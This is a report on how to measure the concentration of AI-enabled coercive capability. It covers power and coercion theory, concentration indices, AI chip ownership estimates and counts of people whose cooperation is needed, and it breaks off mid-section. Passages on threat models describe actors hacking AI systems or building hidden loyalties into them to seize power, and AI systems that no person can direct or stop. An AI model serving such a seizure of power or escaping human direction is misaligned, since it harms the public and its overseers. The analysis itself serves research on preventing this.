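# Measuring how far advanced AI concentrates control over surveillance, cyber operations and weapons

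## What counts as coercive capability, and who controls it

Coercive capability is the means to make people comply against their will by watching, disrupting or harming them, whether or not anyone uses those means. Examples include a police force's camera network, an intelligence agency's tools for breaking into foreign computers, and a missile in its silo. Concentration is the degree to which few actors, rather than many, hold such a capability, and dispersion is the opposite. Advanced AI affects both because software can now do some of the watching, hacking and targeting that rulers and commanders used to need large staffs to do, and because a few companies and governments run the most capable systems.

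There is no accepted measure of how concentrated coercive capability is. Economists have established indices of market concentration, political scientists have adapted some of them to armies and budgets, and a few newer measures have only been proposed. All of these depend on what one decides to count. "Power", "coercion" and "control" each cover several different things, and it is easy to measure one and mistake the result for a measure of another.

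### Power, and what AI might do to it

Most modern definitions of power go back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1922). In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the basis for that probability. Power in this sense is a relation between people and comes in degrees. Weber thought the concept was too broad to be much use on its own, because almost any personal quality or circumstance may let someone impose their will.

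Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt Weber to AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The word "including" widens the idea slightly to cover people who get their way because nobody noticed in time to object. Stead and Hobbs focus on an extreme case, in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They break this case into acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment.

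Acquisition is how an actor gets ahead. The actor may have better models than anyone else, have more of the chips and data centres that models need, or get more out of AI that everybody can use, as a government with a large security apparatus would. A lead in access can grow gradually, or quickly if AI starts to speed up AI research inside one laboratory. It can also appear at once if somebody hacks the systems or makes them loyal to particular people.

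Disempowerment is the use of that power against others. Stead and Hobbs distinguish its coercive and military form from political, economic and epistemic forms (the last meaning control over what people know and believe). The coercive and military form includes automated surveillance and enforcement, and a military lead large enough to neutralise rivals' deterrents. Entrenchment makes the result last. For instance, a leader with loyal AI systems may no longer need a ruling coalition, and a population whose labour and military service nobody needs has little leverage from withholding them.

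The three parts of the definition can occur separately. An actor may acquire overwhelming means and never use them against anyone, and a brutal regime may disempower millions but fall within ten years. A measure of concentrated capability mostly measures acquisition. This is useful because it could give warning before the harm, but a high reading is not evidence that anyone has lost anything yet. The definition also sets a very high bar. A police force that one mayor can turn on opponents falls far below it but is still worth measuring. Later research has used the framework without turning it into a measure of concentration. *PowerBench* (2026) cites the three-part definition but tests how much language models help users who seek to shift power.

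### Threats, offers, arguments and orders

Coercion is one of several ways to exercise power. Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* describes it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Force acts on the body, as when guards lock someone in a cell. A threat leaves the person to act but attaches harm to refusing. Persuasion, by contrast, gives people reasons without changing their options.

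Payment is harder to separate from coercion. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer proposes to make them better off if they agree, so the distinction depends on the baseline for "worse" and "better". Kiener uses a standard example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is morally owed. The same problem arises when a government that has cut off a district's internet for months proposes to restore it for residents who register with the police. Some philosophers hold that certain offers are themselves coercive, such as a badly paid job from an employer who is blocking the worker from finding any other.

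Measurement can avoid much of this dispute by using the account in Scott Anderson's *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010). Most philosophers since Nozick have focused on how a threat puts pressure on the victim's will. Anderson returns to an older view, on which a powerful agent coerces when it creates or exploits a large power disparity to constrain what someone else can do. Prison is then a central case, and a law against murder is coercive even if most people would never kill anyway and the remaining few ignore it. Bluffs also count, because a robber with a fake gun relies on a reputation that robbers with real guns built.

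Anderson's view is practical here because an outside observer can count cells, officers, weapons and computer systems, but can hardly find out what each person in a population would have done without a threat.

Surveillance is harder to classify as coercive, because watching people does not by itself stop them from doing anything. On a strict reading of Anderson, it becomes coercive only when the watcher, or someone the watcher informs, can arrest, fine or ruin the person watched. That seems right, and it explains why surveillance should be included, since it helps enforcers identify whom to punish and makes defiance more likely to be discovered. Cyber operations are easier to classify. Anderson suggests that the power to shut people out of banking and credit may be a new way of disabling them without touching them, and an intruder who can freeze accounts has much the same power.

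In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber described the state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Legitimacy matters because people who believe an order is valid will often obey it without being threatened. Weber also distinguished authority from mere superiority. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller banks has no authority over them unless it can give them instructions that they obey as orders.

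Philosophers disagree about whether a legitimate threat is coercion. On what Kiener calls moralised views, only illegitimate proposals coerce. On the rival views, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does. Anyone measuring capability has good reason to adopt the rival views, because a police force keeps its vehicles, files and software when an unlawful government replaces a lawful one. A measure that excluded lawful force would miss all the means of coercion that the new government inherits.

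This report treats the amount of coercive capability and its distribution separately. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI in authoritarian government, combines them in a similar term, "coercive capacity", which it defines as the extent to which executive powers monopolise force and other compulsion. Under that definition, one cannot ask whether a state's means of coercion grew while the number of people holding them stayed the same.

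### Having the means, using them and directing them

One reason to measure the means of coercion rather than coercive acts is that successful threats leave few traces. If nobody dares to protest, the police arrest no protesters, and the country would look free if judged by its number of arrests.

Counting coercive resources can also mislead, as the political scientist David Baldwin explained in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). Observers regularly expect strong states to prevail when they don't, a pattern Baldwin labelled "the paradox of unrealized power". One explanation is that the strong state lacked skill or will. Baldwin preferred to say that its resources didn't suit the task, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs may deter a nuclear attack but be irrelevant to rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968.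 The theorist Peter Morriss went further and called reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Keith Dowding replies that it need not be a fallacy, depending on how one measures the resources. The sensible course is probably to keep counting resources, but always to specify the purpose and the opponent.

Ownership is a poor guide to who directs those means. Weber classified states by whether the ruler's staff own the tools of administration and war. A lord who relies on an aristocracy with its own arms has to share his rule with it, while one who equips his army from his own granaries and armouries does not, because his soldiers can withhold only their obedience. Weber thought the modern state emerged as monarchs gradually took the means of war and administration from people who had held them in their own right, and brought them all under a single head.

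AI systems further separate ownership from control. A ministry may hold the licence to a surveillance system that a company hosts, updates and can switch off. Someone who hacks a system, or builds a hidden loyalty into it, gains control without changing who legally owns it. Control therefore means the practical ability to direct a capability or to stop its use, and different people may hold these two abilities.

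### The levels at which concentration occurs

Concentration can occur between states, within a state, between states and companies, and within a company. Most of the available figures describe inputs to AI at the level of companies and countries. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, measured every layer of that chain on one index and found that concentration rises upstream from the models. At the upstream end, the holder that matters may be a country with a near-monopoly on refining, which exercises its power through export licences rather than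 prices. These figures show who could deny AI to others, but not who can watch or attack people.

The boundary between states and companies is blurred. An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, imagined the three largest private AI corporations amassing a critical quantity of data and selling it to a government that uses it for surveillance. Counting only the state's own databases would miss most of that capability, so a measure has to include the companies' data as well as the state's police. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats the people and AI itself as centres of power alongside the state and enterprises. For coercive capability, counting AI as a separate holder matters mainly where no person can direct or stop the system. Otherwise, the holder to identify is whoever gives the system its instructions.

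Concentration can fall at one level while rising at another. Suppose two states have software that can read and sort all of a population's messages, but in each state it works only if four agencies under separate heads pool their data. Some years later, twenty states have the software, and in each one a single minister's office runs it. The capability has spread from two states to twenty, but in the original two, control has gone from four offices to one, which leaves a dissident there worse off.

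Policy can have the same effect. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. In a single score that added the levels together, the fall in the company's ability to seize power and the rise in the officials' ability would cancel out.

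### Two states with the same arsenal

Two hypothetical states each have a hundred missiles, identical in range, accuracy and warhead. One official can launch State A's missiles, while twelve officials must all agree to launch State B's. Because each state owns half of the missiles, an index built from national shares would be the same whether both states followed A's rule, both followed B's, or they differed. To tell A from B, a measure would also need to record how many officials must agree to a launch.

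A measure of control would have to count people, or at least offices, inside the state, and do so for a particular action. In State B, a launch requires twelve people, but any one of them can prevent it, so the number of people who control the arsenal depends on whether the action is launching or preventing a launch.

The rule for combining officials' decisions matters as much as the number of officials, so a headcount is not enough either. Suppose each official in a crisis has a one per cent chance of wrongly deciding to launch, independently of the others. If one official decides alone, the risk of a wrongful launch is one per cent. If any one of twelve can launch alone, the risk rises to about 11 per cent (one minus 0.99 to the twelfth power). If all twelve must agree, it falls to 0.01 to the twelfth power, which is effectively zero.

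The near-zero figure holds only if the twelve officials decide independently. If a president appoints all twelve and can dismiss any who refuse, or if all twelve read the same mistaken warning, the risk rises towards that of a single decision-maker. A good measure would have to give less weight to officials who cannot really refuse.

State A's figure of one may be too low. Weber observed that rule without any staff is conceivable but uncommon, since command over many people normally requires a group to carry it out. If crews have to turn keys when State A's official gives the order, they are part of the count, whatever the law says about who decides. One reason AI matters here is that machines could carry out the order instead, leaving no crews to count.

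State B's safeguard can weaken its deterrent. If the twelve cannot confer in the few minutes before an incoming strike lands, or if an enemy can block retaliation by killing one of them, B's missiles deter less well than A's, even though the hardware is the same.

### Four questions for any measure

According to Baldwin's handbook chapter *Power and International Relations*, social scientists widely agree that a statement about power must specify its scope (which behaviour it affects) and its domain (whose behaviour). Without these, "X has power" is as incomplete as "X causes". This report adapts the requirement to coercive capability and adds control and defence, which gives four questions. These are a proposal, not an established standard.

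1. Which capability is it? "Surveillance" is too broad, but "finding a named person in a city within an hour" is something one can check.
2. Who holds it? The holder is whoever possesses the equipment, data, software and trained people, and there may be several.
3. Who directs it? The answer is a set of people and a rule for combining them, and it may differ between starting an action and stopping one.
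4. Against what defence is it effective? Anderson notes that an attempt at coercion can fail if the target neutralises the coercer's power by acting first, by defending itself or by threatening to retaliate.

Coercive capability also depends on how well the targets are defended, which is easy to forget. A tool for breaking into computers may be devastating against a hospital with old software but useless against a bank that installed last week's updates. The capability can therefore rise or fall because of what the targets do, even if its owner does nothing.

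Measures of different capabilities are also hard to add together. For example, there is no natural rate for converting ten thousand cameras into missiles. Baldwin points out that money gives economists a common unit for purchasing power, but politics has nothing comparable, so estimates of an actor's overall power are bound to be controversial.

### Whether dispersion is a good thing

A long tradition in political philosophy implies that a lower measured concentration of control is not always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Coercion* traces this tradition through Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people cannot rely on one another's promises without a common power able to enforce them, and Immanuel Kant, who held that the state may coerce people to stop them from violating each other's freedom. On this view, a state's near-monopoly on force protects the weak from others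 who would use force on them. Spreading coercive capability more widely can undo that protection. For example, an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it, is available both to a small town's security team and to a gang extorting the town.

80,000 Hours lists further benefits that concentration might bring. A sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety, a world with one dominant country would have no great-power war, and fewer people would be able to misuse AI to make biological weapons. But 80,000 Hours doubts that these benefits are decisive, because regulation and international agreements can reduce the same dangers without concentrating power, and the struggle for dominance might be more dangerous than the competition it ends. It also cites the record of unchecked rulers such as the Khmer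 Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, John Locke argued that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands a hundred thousand others is much worse off than a person exposed to the arbitrary power of a hundred thousand men acting separately. The amount of force is the same in both cases, but in the first a single will directs it. Locke objected to force that a ruler may use at his own discretion. He still wanted the state to have the force of the community behind its laws.

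Hobbes and Locke are therefore less opposed than they look, because who holds weapons and who directs their use are separate questions. A state can hold nearly all of a country's weapons, which protects people from private violence, and still require many independent people to agree before anyone uses them on the population. That combination looks better than either private armies or a lone commander, although State B's trouble with the incoming strike suggests that it will have greater drawbacks for some weapons than for others.

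## Measuring how unequally capability is shared

Measuring who holds a capability is easier than measuring who directs it, and economists and political scientists have measured holdings for decades. Their methods calculate each holder's share of the total, then combine the shares into a single number. The formulas for combining them differ, and the choice of formula can determine whether concentration appears to have risen or fallen. None of the formulas measures how authority is distributed within an organisation.

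### Four indices from one list of shares

Suppose three states hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the combat drones in a region. The Herfindahl index, an established measure of how concentrated an industry is, squares each share and adds the results, which gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This is the probability that someone who picked a drone at random, put it back and picked again would get two drones belonging to the same state.

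When N states have equal shares, the Herfindahl index is N × (1/N)², or 1/N, so dividing one by the index gives the number of states. When the shares are unequal, the same division gives the effective number of states. Here that is 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which means the region is as concentrated as it would be if 2.6 states had equal shares.

The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, is based on a graph of the running total of states' shares, added from the smallest holder to the largest. If all shares are equal, the plot is a straight diagonal. Otherwise, it sags below the diagonal. The index is the area between the diagonal and the plot, as a fraction of the triangle under the diagonal. It equals 1 + 1/N − (2/N) × S, where N is the number of states and S is the sum of each state's share multiplied by its rank, with the largest holder ranked first. Here S is 0.5 × 1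 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7, so the index is 0.20.

James Lee Ray and J. David Singer (1973), in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, proposed a further index, CON, for studying small groups of states whose membership changes over time. It is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible with that number of states. If H is the Herfindahl index, the variance of the shares is (H − 1/N)/N. The variance is greatest when one state holds everything, so that H = 1, and it is then (1 − 1/N)/N. Dividing one by the other and taking the square root gives

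CON = √[(H − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

For the drones, CON is about 0.26. The Herfindahl index is higher, at 0.38, because its minimum for three states is 0.33, whereas CON runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (a single holder) for any number of states.

### Ray and Singer's requirements, and their aircraft

Ray and Singer set out four requirements for an index, while stressing that the criteria depend on the purpose of the research.

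1. It should run from zero to one. They thought this convenient but not essential.
2. It should rise when a smaller holder loses some of its share to a larger one, and fall when the reverse happens.
3. It should reflect every holder's share, not just a few of them.
4. It should respond to a change in the number of holders in a way that suits the question.

The combined share of the few largest holders, which journalists and analysts often quote, fails the third requirement. "The top five hold 71 per cent" is true whether the five hold equal shares or one holds far more than the others.

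Most of the usual indices meet the first three requirements or come close. The fourth causes the trouble, and Ray and Singer illustrate it with military aircraft. One state holds 90 per cent of the aircraft in a group of three, and the other two split the rest evenly. Two more states then join, and the leader builds or imports enough aircraft to keep its 90 per cent. Ray and Singer describe the case in words. If the four smaller states now split the remaining 10 per cent evenly, the formulas give these values:

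| Index | Three states | Five states |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl index | 0.815 | 0.8125 |
| Effective number | 1.227 | 1.231 |
| Gini index | 0.567 | 0.700 |
| CON | 0.850 | 0.875 |

The Herfindahl index falls because the last 10 per cent is now split among four holders instead of two. This is the right result for an industry, since two new firms have entered the market, if only barely. It is also right for a small state seeking protection, which now has two more possible suppliers.

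CON rises because one state in five now holds the share that one in three held before. When one state leads and the rest are equal, CON is the leader's excess over an equal share, divided by the largest possible excess. With three states this is (0.9 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or 0.85, and with five it is (0.9 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.875. The rise is the right result for someone asking how far a group of states is from equal footing, because two more states now have a far stronger neighbour. It would be a mistake to read much into either index's change, though, because both show one state dominating before and after, and they differ only over a small movement.

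A bigger difficulty with CON is that it depends on which actors the analyst includes in the group. For the two hypothetical states with a hundred missiles each, CON is 0 (perfect equality) if the group contains only them, but 0.71 if it also contains 193 states with no missiles. The Herfindahl index is 0.5 in both cases. Anyone who reports CON should therefore also list the actors included. In very large groups, 1/N is close to zero, so CON is roughly the square root of the Herfindahl index and adds almost no information.

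CON still has an advantage in groups of moderate size. Ray and Singer imagine five equal holders joined by ten newcomers with 0.1 per cent of the total each. The Herfindahl index falls only from 0.20 to 0.196, although two-thirds of the group now holds almost nothing. CON rises from 0 to 0.37.

The Gini index is the least useful of these measures for coercive capability, partly because it does not distinguish domination from exclusion. In a group of five states, shares of 70, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent give a Gini index of 0.50, and so do shares of 50, 25, 25, 0 and 0. In the first group, four weak states face one dominant state. In the second, three armed states might restrain one another, while two have no means of defence. The Herfindahl index is 0.51 for the first group and 0.38 for the second. The Gini index also stays the same if every security agency in a country is split into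 two equal halves that answer to different people, whereas the Herfindahl index halves.

### Shares of what?

A state's share of a single kind of equipment is simple to calculate. To compare states as a whole, political scientists have mostly used the Composite Index of National Capability, developed by Singer's Correlates of War project. The index averages a state's share of the world total for six components, weighted equally: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. It is an established measure of what Ray and Singer call "power potential", which is quite different from usable force. In 2007, China had about 20 per cent of world capability on this index and the United States about 14. China ranked higher in large part because of its population and steel production.

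Because every score is a share of the group's total, a state's score falls when new states enter, even if it has lost nothing. A new entrant can also reverse the order of two states that have not changed. Suppose the score averages two components, steel and soldiers. State X has 60 units of steel and 30 of soldiers, and State Y has 40 and 70, so Y leads with an average of 55 per cent to X's 45. Then a third state joins with no steel and 300 units of soldiers. X still has 60 per cent of the steel but now only 7.5 per cent of the soldiers, for an average of 33.75. Y has 40 and 17.5 per cent, for an average of 28.75. X has overtaken Y because the new state's soldiers cut Y's lead in that component from 40 percentage points to 10, while X's lead in steel stayed at 20.

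Kelly Kadera and Gerald Sorokin, in *Measuring National Power* (2004), criticised the index for this sensitivity and proposed multiplying the shares and taking a root instead of averaging them. In the example, this keeps X at 80 per cent of Y's score whoever else joins. But a state with none of one component scores zero overall.

A related mistake is to put world scores for a few states straight into a concentration formula without first rescaling them to add up to one within the group. The 2007 scores for China and the United States, squared and added, come to about 0.06, which would suggest a very dispersed pair, and CON would require the square root of a negative number. After rescaling, the Herfindahl index for the pair is 0.51.

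Ray and Singer's interest in measuring concentration came from a study of war. In *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War*, Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) used CON to measure how unequally capability was distributed among the five to eight major powers at five-year intervals from 1820 to 1965, and compared it with how much war those powers fought. One theory held that an even balance keeps the peace because nobody can be confident of winning. A rival theory held that dominance keeps the peace because the weak know they would lose. Higher concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century, as the first theory predicts, but with less war in the twentieth, as the second predicts.

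The relationship changes direction at the turn of a century and rests on about thirty observations, so it is a weak basis for forecasting, and later tests did not strengthen it. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (1981), in *Risk, Power Distributions, and the Likelihood of War*, found that no particular distribution of power reliably predicted either war or peace over a similar period. Edward Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, reported that major-power wars started most often at middling levels of concentration. If Mansfield is right, a rise in CON could make war more or less likely, depending on where it starts. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability scores that underlie CON and found that the ratio of two states' scores was barely better than guesswork at predicting who prevails in a militarised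 dispute. CON is an established way to describe how capability is distributed, but nobody has shown what follows from a high value.

### Who has the computing power

The best available data on the distribution of AI concern chips, and most come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many have been sold and to whom. Epoch usually counts chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which puts the total near 20 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the next four companies: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million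 for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

The previous section cited Stead and Hobbs, who say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. That is too high on Epoch AI's data, where the three own about 11 million of the 20 million, or 55 per cent. It takes five companies to reach two-thirds, and Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs's figure may come from the market for cloud computing in general. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft control two-thirds of that market, which includes a great deal of ordinary web hosting and storage.

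The other claim, that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, is more plausible, but it measures spending rather than computing power. It probably derives from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates both the cost and the computing power of the chips each designer has sold. Nvidia's share of total computing power is smaller, at just over 60 per cent according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Part of the gap arises because the first figure covers one quarter's sales and the second covers chips accumulated over years. Price probably matters too, because Google gets its own chips made without paying Nvidia's margin. Squaring Nvidia's share alone gives a Herfindahl index of at least about 0.69 by value, but at least about 0.36 by computing power.

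For owners, the five companies' squared shares add up to 0.124. Epoch doesn't itemise all the smaller owners, but if none is bigger than Oracle, they add at most about 0.014. The Herfindahl index is therefore between 0.12 and 0.14, and the effective number of owners is seven or eight. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18, so by their standard this one is only moderately concentrated, but that threshold is meant to identify mergers that might raise prices and has no particular meaning for coercion. A Gini index would be almost worthless because it depends on how many small firms hold the remainder. It would be 0.51 if there were fifteen of equal size and 0.71 if there were 995.

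The ownership figures are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, divides that half using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what each company says it spends on equipment. The estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Moving Google from one end of that range to the other changes the five companies' part of the Herfindahl index from 0.11 to 0.13, so this uncertainty matters less than the choice of unit.

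### Owners, users, countries and alliances

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented capacity under the cloud company that owns it, so it doesn't show how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use, since they rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI had the highest estimate, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million, Anthropic with 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory with just under 1 million and SpaceXAI with 0.6 million. DeepMind's range runs from 1 to 2.5 million, so it could easily have used more than OpenAI. Its estimated use was still only about a third of the computing power its parent company owned.

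Inequality can also be measured between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. These figures count chips by location, regardless of who owns them. The American share seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

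Policy proposals sometimes treat the United States and its allies as a bloc, as the title of the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* suggests. A measure of concentration could do the same, and its result would depend on how many of the remaining countries belong to the bloc.

| Unit | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Company that owns the chips | 0.12–0.14 | 7–8 |
| Developer that uses them (five leading developers only) | 0.22 | 4.5 |
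| Country where the chips are | 0.53–0.54 | 1.8–1.9 |
| Home country of the owner | 0.51–0.91 | 1.1–2.0 |
| United States and allies as one bloc | 0.53–0.82 | 1.2–1.9 |

The table illustrates the measures by applying established formulas to recent estimates. The ranges show how much the results depend on small holders that Epoch doesn't break down. The developer row covers only about 6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, so it describes concentration among the leading developers, not worldwide.

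The same chips can fairly be described as spread over seven or eight companies or as located in fewer than two countries. Which description matters depends on who can give orders. The owner is the right unit for judging whether one chief executive could cut off a customer, and the host country is the right unit for judging whether a government could requisition data centres on its soil. Counting an alliance as one holder makes sense only if all its members would act together.

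China's share depends even more on these choices. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' holdings at just over 5 per cent of the world total, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate of the smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of everything China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds remote access and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be 14 per cent of a 20-million total. ChinaTalk is confident of the 2.8 million figure only to within an order of magnitude.

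China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* notes that China's share in Epoch's ownership data rises to around 11 per cent if measured in electrical power. This is presumably because Chinese companies have less efficient chips. Banyan Hill gives China 18 per cent of the world's chips by number but less than 10 per cent of their computing power. Available figures for China's share range from 5 to 18 per cent, so someone could make China look weak or strong by choosing which one to cite.

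Even the H100-equivalent may be going out of date. It measures peak calculation speed, but running AI agents on long tasks also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculation grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the agent-running capacity but only 50 per cent of the peak calculation capacity, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A surveillance service or hacking team would care more about running models than about peak arithmetic, so a company or country with many Blackwell chips is probably better placed for surveillance or hacking than its H100-equivalents suggest. The agent-running figures are also theoretical. In a check on one real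 model, the newest Blackwell systems achieved about half the predicted throughput.

### From chips to force

Chips become a means of coercion only if several other conditions are met. The holder must be able to direct the chips, which an owner who has rented them out may not be able to do. The holder also needs a model good enough for the job, and the developers of the best models may restrict access to them. The model needs something to work on, such as camera footage, intercepted messages or a route into somebody's network. Someone or something, such as a police officer, a drone or malicious code, must then act on the output. Finally, the operation has to work against the target's defences.

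These inputs mostly complement one another, so a surplus of one doesn't make up for the lack of another. An index of chips can't show that Google, which has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, has no police force, or that a country with an enormous police force has no capable models.

The share indices also assume that capability grows roughly in proportion to computing power, which looks wrong for some tasks. Suppose, using an invented number, that a security service needs 50,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of one per cent of the world total, to transcribe and search every phone call in its country. A government with that much could watch its whole population, and would gain nothing for this purpose from having a hundred times more. The concentration of most of the world's chips in America, which raises the Herfindahl index, would not make that government's citizens safer.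 For a task with a threshold, it is better to count how many actors are above it than to calculate their shares. Shares are more informative in a contest where each side's computing power works against the other's, as it might when two states' AI systems search the same software for weaknesses.

Computing power can also be a liability. On 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged another data centre in Bahrain (Clancy and Naugle, *AI Sovereignty*, 2026). Iran is not among the large holders of computing power in any of Epoch's figures, yet it could disrupt services across the region with cheap drones.

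Clancy and Naugle nonetheless propose measures that link computing power to national power. They draw an analogy with air forces, where a small fleet of the latest generation of fighters can beat a larger fleet of old ones, and where a country that cannot build its own aircraft depends on whoever sells them. They measure national power in AI by a country's total computing power for running models and by the number of frontier models it has in the current generation, the last three generations and all generations so far. Two ratios measure sovereignty: the share of the country's computing power that comes from its own resources, and the same share for its frontier models.

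These measures are only a proposal, and Clancy and Naugle call them notional. The paper assumes that a country's total computing power determines both its AI power and its sovereignty, so it is not evidence that chips produce power. Under the model counts, a country with five mediocre frontier models would outscore a country with one excellent one, and models from all generations count, including those nobody would use any more. Open-weight models complicate the sovereignty ratio. No foreign supplier can take back a model that a country has downloaded, but the country may be unable to build the next one.

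The sovereignty ratios are also easy to misread, because they can rise when a country loses power. A country that runs 100 units of computing power, 20 of its own and 80 on loan from an ally, has a sovereignty of 0.2. If the ally withdraws its units, the country owns all 20 that remain, so its sovereignty rises to 1 while its power falls by four-fifths. Clancy and Naugle present power and sovereignty side by side, and anyone who uses the ratios should do the same.

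The proposal does capture dependence, which a table of shares leaves out. If two countries each run a tenth of the world's AI, but one uses its own chips and the other uses chips that a foreign government can switch off, the second has much less control over any force that relies on them.

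## Counting the people whose cooperation is needed

Officers, technicians and guards inside a country can stop a capability from being used by refusing to operate it, just as a foreign supplier can by switching it off. Counting them takes two numbers: the smallest sufficient group, which is the fewest people who can together order and carry out an action, and the smallest blocking group, which is the fewest people whose joint refusal is enough to stop it. Both ideas come from game theory, where a minimal winning coalition is a group that can win, but not if any member leaves. Using them to measure control over surveillance, hacking or weapons is only a proposal.

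### Five officers and an administrator

Suppose any three of five officers can authorise a strike. The smallest sufficient group is three. The smallest blocking group is also three, because if only two officers refuse, the other three can still authorise the strike. In general, if any k of n people can authorise an action, the smallest sufficient group is k and the smallest blocking group is n − k + 1.

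Now suppose the ministry lets an outside administrator of the command software order a strike without the officers' approval, but not cancel one that three officers have authorised. The smallest sufficient group falls to one. The smallest blocking group rises to four, because the administrator and three of the officers must all refuse. This rise means that a strike has become harder to stop, though it is easy to misread as an extra safeguard.

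Adding the administrator makes a mistaken strike roughly a thousand times more likely, even though the officers' own rule hasn't changed. If each person independently has a one per cent chance of error, as in the earlier example of twelve officials, three of the five officers will wrongly order a strike in about one crisis in 100,000. With the administrator added, a strike will be wrongly ordered in just over one crisis in a hundred.

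A high sufficient number and a low blocking number restrain the use of force, but they also make it unreliable. If each official has a ten per cent chance of being out of reach when an attack comes, the three-of-five rule prevents a response less than one per cent of the time. State B, whose twelve officials must all agree to a launch, would be unable to respond 72 per cent of the time.

The numbers also depend on how crews are organised. If the five officers rely on a single crew of two, both of whom must turn a key, the smallest group that can launch a strike is five people (three officers and the crew), and either crew member can block it alone. If there are ten such crews and any one of them can launch, a strike still takes five people, but crew members can block it only if at least one person in every crew refuses. The smallest group that can stop a strike is then again three officers.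 A refusal counts only if nobody can replace the person who refuses in time for the strike.

Neither number measures how power varies within a group. If the chair of the five officers must be one of the three who agree, the chair has more power than each of the other four. The smallest sufficient group is still three, while the smallest blocking group falls to one because the chair can block alone.

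### Why 49 per cent can be worth no more than 1 per cent

In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed an index that measures each person's share of the power to decide. The Shapley-Shubik index is an established tool for studying voting in committees and legislatures, but it needs to be adapted for armed force.

In a hypothetical country, three commanders control 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the troops, and seizing the capital requires at least 51 per cent. If the commanders join a plot one at a time, the pivotal commander is the one who raises the total to at least 51 per cent. The three can join in six orders, and each commander's power is the fraction of those orders in which he is pivotal.

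- If the commander with 50 joins first, whoever comes second is pivotal. That happens in two of the six orders, once with the 49 and once with the 1.
- In the other four orders, the commander with 50 joins second or third and is always the pivotal one, because the other two have only 50 per cent between them.

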